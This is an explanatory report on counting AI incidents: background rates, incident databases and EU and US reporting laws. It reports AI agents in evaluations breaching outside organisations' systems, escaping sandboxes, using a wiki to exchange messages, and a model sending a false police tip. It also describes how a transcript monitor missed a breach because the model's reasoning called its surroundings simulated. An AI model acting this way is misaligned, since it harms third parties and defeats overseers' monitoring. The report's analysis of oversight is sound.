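The check works because a doctor cannot tell polio from other causes of paralysis at first sight. The same people therefore have to notice and report both, and a laboratory tests stool samples to find out which it is. Vaccination reduces polio but not the other causes, so the rate of paralysis from those causes should stay about the same when polio disappears.

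An AI deployer needs to count a background event that also looks like harm to the person reporting it but does not depend on how well the system works. For the bank, the closest match may be mistaken complaints, in which a customer says the assistant quoted the wrong fee but the transcript shows the fee was correct. Suppose the bank receives 50 of these a month, along with complaints about harmful answers. If the assistant becomes safer, those complaints about harmful answers should fall and the mistaken ones should stay near 50. If the complaint form breaks or becomes hard to find, both should fall. A drop from 50 to 30 mistaken complaints would happen by chance in only about one comparison in 40.

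The bank would first have to learn how steady the rate of mistaken complaints is. A clearer fee page could reduce customers' confusion, and a price rise could increase it. Reviewers would also have to investigate and record mistaken complaints instead of deleting them, because the bank needs them for its background count.

False alarms can serve the same purpose in automated detection. In the example of the AI reviewer, it marked almost the same number of harmless conversations in both months (9,980 and 9,988), although harm had fallen by 40%. If that number suddenly halved while use and subject matter stayed the same, the reviewer would probably have changed.

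### Anthropic's searches of its own records

In 2026 Anthropic found serious incidents by searching records it had mostly left unread. The records came from cybersecurity evaluations, in which its Claude models tried to break into simulated systems. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

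When Anthropic published the review, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity. A log that relied on victims' reports would therefore have had no entry for either. Anthropic's own checks had also missed the incidents. The company later acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. The three incidents involved six runs, or one in every 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

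The first search was also incomplete. In a follow-up assessment that September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI-run "agentic search" to get through the large volume of transcripts quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, whereas the July review had dated the earliest incidents to April.

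The bank could make the same mistake by auditing a random sample of transcripts from an incomplete archive. Conversations from an old version of the app, for example, might be stored elsewhere, and a larger sample would still miss them. The bank should compare the number of transcripts in the archive with the number of conversations in another record, such as its bill from the company that supplies the model.

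An audit also depends on the original records surviving any fault in the reporting channel. The Next Web notes that while Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers and their logs were off, the only way to find the traffic they should have flagged was to go back to the raw transcripts. If the company had kept only the flags, it would have had no record of that traffic to search.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a larger scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

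The scan found all four known incidents again, which shows that it covered the right records and that both stages could recognise such cases. As a measure of the scan's catch rate, this is like a seeded test with four seeds, where finding all four gives a 95% interval of 51% to 100%. The real uncertainty is greater, because all four incidents occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the scan.

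The lack of new incidents is more informative, because it means many similar incidents are unlikely to remain in those records. If there were five others, and the scan had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it would have had a 1 in 32 chance of missing them all. The result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because the first stage filtered out transcripts without signs of internet access before Claude could review them.

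Capture–recapture leads to the same conclusion. The July search found three incidents, the larger scan found four, and three were in both, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. But both searches looked for internet access, and the larger scan used the July search's results. This made them more likely to find the same cases, which tends to make the estimate too low.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out smaller incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four further categories of behaviour, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and reports minimal real-world impact. They don't contradict the scan's result,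 but a lower severity threshold would bring the count above four.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor reads transcripts after the fact, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts. In the most serious incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, this monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

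Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm. When given only the actions and results, it flagged nothing.

The bank's AI reviewer could be misled in a similar way, because a wrong fee may come with a fluent explanation of why it is right. The bank could run the review twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the quoted fee and the official price, and have staff check any conversation that either review marks.

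### METR's review of the monitoring

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

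They had less confidence in Anthropic's ability to detect a problem. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but withheld from the public one led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A low number of alerts from such monitoring is therefore weak evidence that little went wrong. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, there will be less reason for reassurance as they become more capable.

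The review offers an outside judgement but no independent count of incidents. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not search transcripts for incidents the company had missed. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

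A separate METR investigation could come closer to an independent count. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from the four incidents and from other periods, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR could use this access to draw its own sample from the full archive, including transcripts that Anthropic's scan did not select for review.

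## How much do public AI incident databases miss?

Public AI incident databases miss most harms, because a journalist usually has to cover a harm before it can enter a database. The number of entries can therefore change for reasons unrelated to safety. This makes the databases less useful as an independent count, even though they don't depend on any one company's reporting channel.

### How three databases collect entries

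The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project, relies on people to submit news articles, court filings and social media posts. Its editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 84% of the 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Most submit incidents they happen to read about, though some search for them.

The AIID covers alleged harm and "near harm", which includes some near misses. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry, so one entry can cover many victims. Incident 1824, for example, is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. If a newspaper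 reported that the invented bank's assistant had given 300 customers the same wrong overdraft fee, the AIID would probably record one incident.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically takes groups of related articles from a news service called Event Registry and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Hazards include warnings about the future. As of early December 2026, six of the nine entries dated 2 December were hazards, among them Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction.

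The monitor also counts some events more than once. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same event can become a separate entry. Another entry dated 2 December concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which first made the news in 2025.

People also choose what goes into the AIAAIC repository. Its full name, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, indicates a broader scope than harm caused by AI.

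### Why the totals differ so much

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AIID's total for 2025.

Both databases have grown faster since then. The AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers incidents as it adds them, and Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, lists the new ones every three months in *AI Incident Roundup*. The table draws on Atherton (2025) and Atherton (2026), except for the last row, which comes from the AIID's home page.

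| Period | Incidents added to the AIID |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 |

The OECD's total rose from 14,530 entries in mid-2026 to about 19,565 in early December. Of the mid-2026 entries, 5,312 (about a third) were hazards.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of company disclosures, combined all three databases in September 2026. It removed OECD entries in which AI had not caused harm and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and more than twice as many, 6,129, came only from the OECD's automated search. The OECD's monitor held about 17,000 entries at the time, so nearly two-thirds of them were probably hazards, duplicates,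 or incidents that the other two databases already had.

The gap can be much larger for a single subject. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They excluded duplicates, so AIAAIC and the AIID may have held more of these cases than were counted for them.

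### Which harms the databases miss

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that it accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Lower use of AI may explain part of the gap, but Iradukunda argues that much of the harm never becomes public because few organisations in Africa monitor it. Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to discover than a biased decision inside an institution.

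An editor's search of Kosovo's news suggests that the AIID misses many incidents elsewhere. After reading about fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton went back through earlier local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. If Africa accounts for 4.2% of the entire database, that is about 70 incidents. Kosovo's higher count per person is probably due to Atherton's search rather than to far more AI harm there.

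Language contributes to these gaps. Some AIID contributors use machine translation to find foreign cases, but Allmendinger and colleagues warn that all three databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Slow harms are hard to record even when editors know about them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, and whether each family should count as a separate incident. Harm from a recommendation system that spreads misinformation is even harder to record, because it may be visible only across thousands of people.

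Private harms are also unlikely to make the news. Researchers can find some of them in what users post online. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that had acted against their users' wishes or concealed what they were doing. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from 183,420 transcripts. The AIID added about 220 incidents of all kinds in a similar six-month period. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the 698 caused no harm and would not qualify for the AIID.

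Monthly incidents in the X data rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold, so public interest alone is less likely to have caused the increase in incidents. But people may have used AI agents more, or become more willing to post screenshots of them.

### What companies disclose

Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they hold the complaints and transcripts. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they rarely share them because a written account of how a product harmed someone may help that person sue. McGregor founded the AIID expecting companies and governments to contribute incident data, but writes that this has not happened as he hoped.

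US-listed companies must disclose important risks to investors in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether those filings cover the harms in the databases. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder agreed closely with the models on samples. They then compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after each incident.

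For 950 incidents (50%), the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either time. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false information or security faults, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

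The 50% coverage rate uses a lenient standard, because one general warning that AI may produce false information counts as covering every later incident of that type. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because companies' warnings became broader. A company that listed all 24 risk types would bring its share to zero even if it reported no incidents.

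Filings are therefore a poor independent count of incidents. They also leave out unlisted companies, such as OpenAI at the time, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the Commission. The study started from incidents already in the databases, so it can't show how many harms both the databases and the filings missed.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate harm without relying on the number of database entries. They start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. They then estimate total harm and total exposure for two periods from whatever public data exist. They use the number of database entries only as a minimum for total harm. If the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they give no answer.

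Comparing the two periods places the problem in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falls | Mitigating | Receding |

The researchers apply the method to US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The AIID had 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The OECD's monitor had 8 in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only 1 individual case remained in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

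Their own estimate is about a million times larger than the AIID's count for 2024. For January of that year, it works like this:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, of whom about 18% were in the US. It received about 75% of visits to the main AI platforms, which implies 140 × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million weekly chatbot users in the US.
2. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That gives about 51,000 conversations a week.
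3. The researchers estimate from OpenAI's tests that about 60% of responses to such conversations were "undesired". That gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week.

The calculation is repeated for each month with updated figures, and the undesired share is lowered to 20% in August 2025 and 8% in October 2025 to reflect newer models.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
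| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% |

Exposure tripled and the harm rate nearly halved, so the case falls under "mitigating". But the AIID's matching entries rose sixfold, which doubled the number of entries per unit of exposure, and a reader relying on that ratio would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

### How reliable is the estimate of 2.4 million?

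The figure of 2.4 million is probably too high. OpenAI measured the undesired share on conversations it described as "challenging", and ordinary ones may go wrong less often. If they went wrong a tenth as often, the total for 2024 would be 240,000. OpenAI may also label a response undesired for a lesser fault than failing to discourage self-harm. But the 0.15% includes only explicit signs of suicidal intent, and one user may have several such conversations in a week, so the true exposure could be higher.

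Dividing 2 by 2.4 million also doesn't give the AIID's capture rate, because both AIID entries concern suicides, while the estimate counts bad conversations, many of which may have led to no further harm. Nobody knows what proportion of those conversations contributed to serious self-harm, but if it were one in 10,000, there would have been 240 such cases, and the AIID would have captured fewer than 1% of them.

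The estimated improvement is more reliable than the total. The researchers' simulation allows for harm estimates that are wrong by a factor of two and exposure estimates wrong by a factor of 1.5. It gives a 58.6% probability of "mitigating", 9.8% of "escalating" and 31.6% of no clear answer. But it varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. Overestimating the number of users would make both totals too high without changing the harm rate.

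The estimated harm rate depends mainly on whether OpenAI's test results hold for real conversations and for other companies' chatbots. If ChatGPT handled 60% of these conversations in late 2025 and no other chatbot improved, the 2025 estimate would rise from 4 million to about 5.4 million harmful conversations, and the harm rate from 33% to 44%, still well below 60%. If the newer models did better only in OpenAI's tests, the improvement could disappear entirely.

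Yearly totals also hide changes within a year. Under the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 130,000 by December. Someone comparing only the yearly totals would see harm rising and miss the later fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a reversal within a period.

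### What could make a database's count fall?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) could record fewer incidents if it lost an editor or funding. The Kosovo search shows how much one editor can add in three months. In January 2026 the AIID announced a trial partnership with AI safety and compliance organisations, explaining that it needed lasting funding as well as money for individual projects. It has added incidents faster since then, so there is no sign yet that funding problems have reduced the count. Readers can check for signs of either problem using the daily calendar of submissions and the list of most active contributors in the AIID's *Apps and Summaries*.

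**Fading media attention.** The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this may only mean that other AI news has grown faster. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton attributes part of the past rise in AIID incidents to closer media scrutiny, so the count could also fall when scrutiny fades. Booth reports that entries about AI-generated misinformation and discrimination decreased in 2025, while entries about scams and harmful chatbot conversations grew. Journalists may have moved on to newer subjects, but a real decline in misinformation and discrimination would produce the same pattern.

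The OECD's AI incident monitor depends on Event Registry, so its count would drop if large publishers stopped that service from collecting their articles. The AI Incident Database's editors prefer sources without a paywall, so its count could also drop if more publishers added paywalls. There seems to be no documented case of either count falling for these reasons.

**New definitions.** Atherton and McGregor published a second version of the AIID's editorial guide on 1 October 2026. Under this version, a long-running campaign and the separate events within it can each have an entry, a clarification that could raise the incident count. Its rules also exclude most events in which a system's own safeguard prevented harm, and the count would fall if editors applied that exclusion more strictly.

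The OECD may have removed or merged many entries in its incident database at once. The database had about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. If the lower total is the later one, the total fell by nearly 600 within days.

**Late entry of old cases** has the strongest evidence. Of the first 122 incidents in the AIID's May to July 2026 batch, only 41 have dates in those three months, and 47 date from 2025 or earlier. As with Tesla's late crash reports, a chart by incident date will show too few recent cases, while a chart by date of entry will rise and fall with the editors' backlog. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing. The AIID batch includes at least 37 incidents from 2025, enough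 to raise that year's total of 362 by about 10%.

### Does underreporting grow as AI becomes routine?

A chatbot's invented legal citation made the news in 2023, but the hundredth such case may not. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suspect that growing underreporting of familiar kinds of incident outweighs the extra entries from public interest in AI.

One paper compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The use index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. The incident index grew 3.8-fold and the use index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data series.

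Trout and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, although they call it directional rather than definitive. But the ratio combines the harm rate with the capture rate. If the harm rate had not changed, the same ratio would require the capture rate to fall to a fifth of its 2023 level. That is possible for news-based entries, because news organisations could hardly publish 19 times as many stories about AI failures.

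OpenAI's own figures don't depend on journalists, so they offer a limited check on the AIID. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. AIID incidents per ChatGPT message fell by about 73%. Growing underreporting would produce this gap. However, OpenAI may have become better at detecting abuse, and the AIID also covers self-driving cars and other systems unrelated to ChatGPT.

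The self-harm case shows that databases can also capture a larger share of some harms as AI use grows. After several deaths and lawsuits drew attention, self-harm entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) grew faster than exposure, even though the estimated harm rate fell. Underreporting probably grows for familiar, minor failures, but not for every kind of harm.

A better test would start with harms identified from a source other than the news. Trout and colleagues identified 173 lawsuits filed from 2023 to 2025 over generative AI and related systems, and someone could check what share of each year's suits appears in the AIID. If that share fell steadily, the argument would be much stronger, at least for harms that lead to lawsuits.

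### Comparing a company's log with the databases

The bank can't use a database total to check its own incident count. A customer who loses €15 to a wrong fee is very unlikely to appear in the news, so the AIID would probably have no entry about the bank whether its assistant gave 2,000 harmful answers or 4,000. If reports fell in both the bank's log and the AIID in the same month, that wouldn't confirm an improvement either, because the two cover different harms and can fall for unrelated reasons.

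Individual entries are more useful, because if the AIID lists an incident at the bank that is missing from the bank's log, staff can trace where the report got lost. The bank will have too few public incidents to estimate precisely what share the log captures. If the log contained three of five, the 95% interval for that share would be 23% to 88%. Incidents that make the news are also easier to notice than most, so even this range could be too high for the bank's ordinary errors.

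The bank can also use incidents at other companies to check its own reporting. One AIID entry from May 2026 concerns a Meta support chatbot that reportedly let attackers take over Instagram accounts. If the bank's assistant can change customers' login details, the bank could search its transcripts for similar attempts. Any that succeeded but never reached its log would show a gap in its reporting channel.

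Finally, the databases record what the news was covering at the time. Complaints about Tesla's braking, for example, may have risen and fallen with publicity. If the bank's complaints did the same during a wave of stories about chatbot errors, the bank should compare the new count with counts from the months before the coverage began.

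## What do legal reporting duties leave out?

Companies hold the complaints and transcripts that public databases lack, and a few laws now require some companies to report incidents to a government. The main laws in Europe and the United States are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws apply to few companies and mostly to very serious harm, so an authority could receive no reports for a year while AI systems harmed many people.

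The invented bank's assistant gives 2,000 harmful answers a month, and none of these laws would require the bank to report any of them. The bank did not develop a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). A €15 loss is not serious harm to property, and answering questions about fees is not a use the EU classes as high-risk.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
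|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California's |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
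| Who receives the report | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | National authorities or the AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each country; as for Article 55 if the AI Office supervises the system | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
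| In force in December 2026? | Yes | In practice, not before December 2027 | Yes | No, starts in 2027 |

These duties are also new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. No authority yet has a series of reports long enough to measure a fall.

### What no reports would mean in the EU

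The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act. Two companies with identical incidents could therefore report different numbers without either one hiding anything.

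Under Article 55, companies report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that a transitional period applies to models released before 2 August 2025. A lack of reports about an older model may just mean that the duty has not started.

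A lack of reports under Article 73 currently means even less. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The EU's July 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) keep August 2026 as the start date for both articles. But they postpone the rules that define a high-risk system to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 applies to few or no systems. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists incident reporting among the delayed duties.

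Some systems may stay exempt after those dates. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the bank built a separate system to assess loan applicants, launched it in 2026 and never changed its design significantly, it might never have to report an incident under Article 73.

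The amendments also split the reports between authorities. Some providers, including many that built both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, have to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's country. Counting only the reports that providers send directly to national authorities will miss these cases, but adding up both authorities' records without matching them will count the cases twice.

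### What no reports would mean in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers incidents in which a frontier model causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some in which a model deceives its developer. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Many thefts, privacy breaches and financial losses could therefore occur in a year without reports.

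The public cannot easily check what companies have reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state can share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none to report or companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

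The penalty gives companies only a weak reason to report. O'Melveny, a law firm, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum would be €600 million. In both places, a company risks a fine only if someone discovers an incident it did not report.

New York's reporting duty and a similar one in Illinois both start at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the trigger in both states as essentially the same as California's. If a company reported an incident in New York but not in California, the difference would therefore suggest a fault in its reporting, but the two states would have to compare their records to find it.

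### How OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the breach did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A count of reports required by SB 53 would omit this incident, although OpenAI, Hugging Face and the state all knew about it.

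OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta note that the incident arguably falls outside the definition, since it caused no death, serious property damage or other listed harm. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

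The AI Act may also not cover the model involved. Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If Article 55 doesn't cover unreleased models, a company could have many serious incidents during internal tests without having to report any.

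In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Asking about monitoring can reveal why a company has reported so little.

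Another OpenAI incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to count these reports. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

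Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on this incident, but Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission could resolve such contradictions, without revealing anything sensitive, by publishing a list of the incidents reported to it.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

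SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day they discover it. The deadline therefore never starts for incidents a company misses because it doesn't look for them. Anthropic, for example, found three breaches in its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If SB 53 had covered the incident, Anthropic would probably have met the 15-day deadline, although the police complained of a delay of about two months. New York's 72-hour limit would have shortened only the part of that delay that came after detection.

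A report can also be overlooked after the company sends it. When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government site with Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the breach. An email to such an inbox could sit unnoticed among thousands of routine enquiries, and the company could still truthfully say it had reported the incident.

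### Federal requests in October 2026

Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment. In October 2026 the federal government began to ask for such reports anyway. Hoefer describes three steps:

1. Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications on a live government website during a test. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.
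2. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.
3. The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

The voluntary practices cover incidents that SB 53 leaves out. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. The practices also define near misses and set up channels for sharing information about them with the three agencies.

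An event does not count as a control incident if an attacker directed the agent's actions, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This distinction makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but it means the count could fall because companies blame attackers more often. The agencies could check for this by counting both kinds of event.

Since the practices are voluntary, a lack of reports may only mean that companies chose not to take part. A company that ignored the White House's demand would not clearly be breaking a reporting law, even though the demand sounds compulsory.

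### Should companies have to report near misses?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and rules on what data companies must keep. These changes would cover the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's reporting threshold. Near misses can also reveal weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

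One objection is that a wider duty would bury important reports among trivial ones. A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the current threshold, saying SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Suppose the bank had to report 400 near misses a month on top of its 100 logged incidents. If each extra report took four hours to investigate and write, the work would occupy about ten full-time employees.

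Combining near misses with incidents could also hide a change in the number of incidents. If logged incidents fell from 100 to 60 and near misses stayed at 400, the total would fall from 500 to 460. That is a drop of only 1.3 standard errors, compared with 3.2 for the logged incidents alone. An authority can avoid this problem by publishing the two counts separately, but it would still have the extra work.

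Making these reports mandatory would also not ensure that companies send them, because a near miss leaves no victim who might reveal the omission.

### Smaller and open models

Another proposal is to cover more kinds of AI. In a Citizens and Technology Lab memo, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the RAISE Act for selecting models by the computing power and money used to train them. They would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. A small model that can send payments may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions.

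Reporting laws can also miss incidents involving open models, which anyone can download and run. If the bank ran an open model on its own servers, the model's developer would see neither the conversations nor the complaints, so it could comply fully with a reporting law and still have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang propose that reporting cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that adapt and deploy a model.

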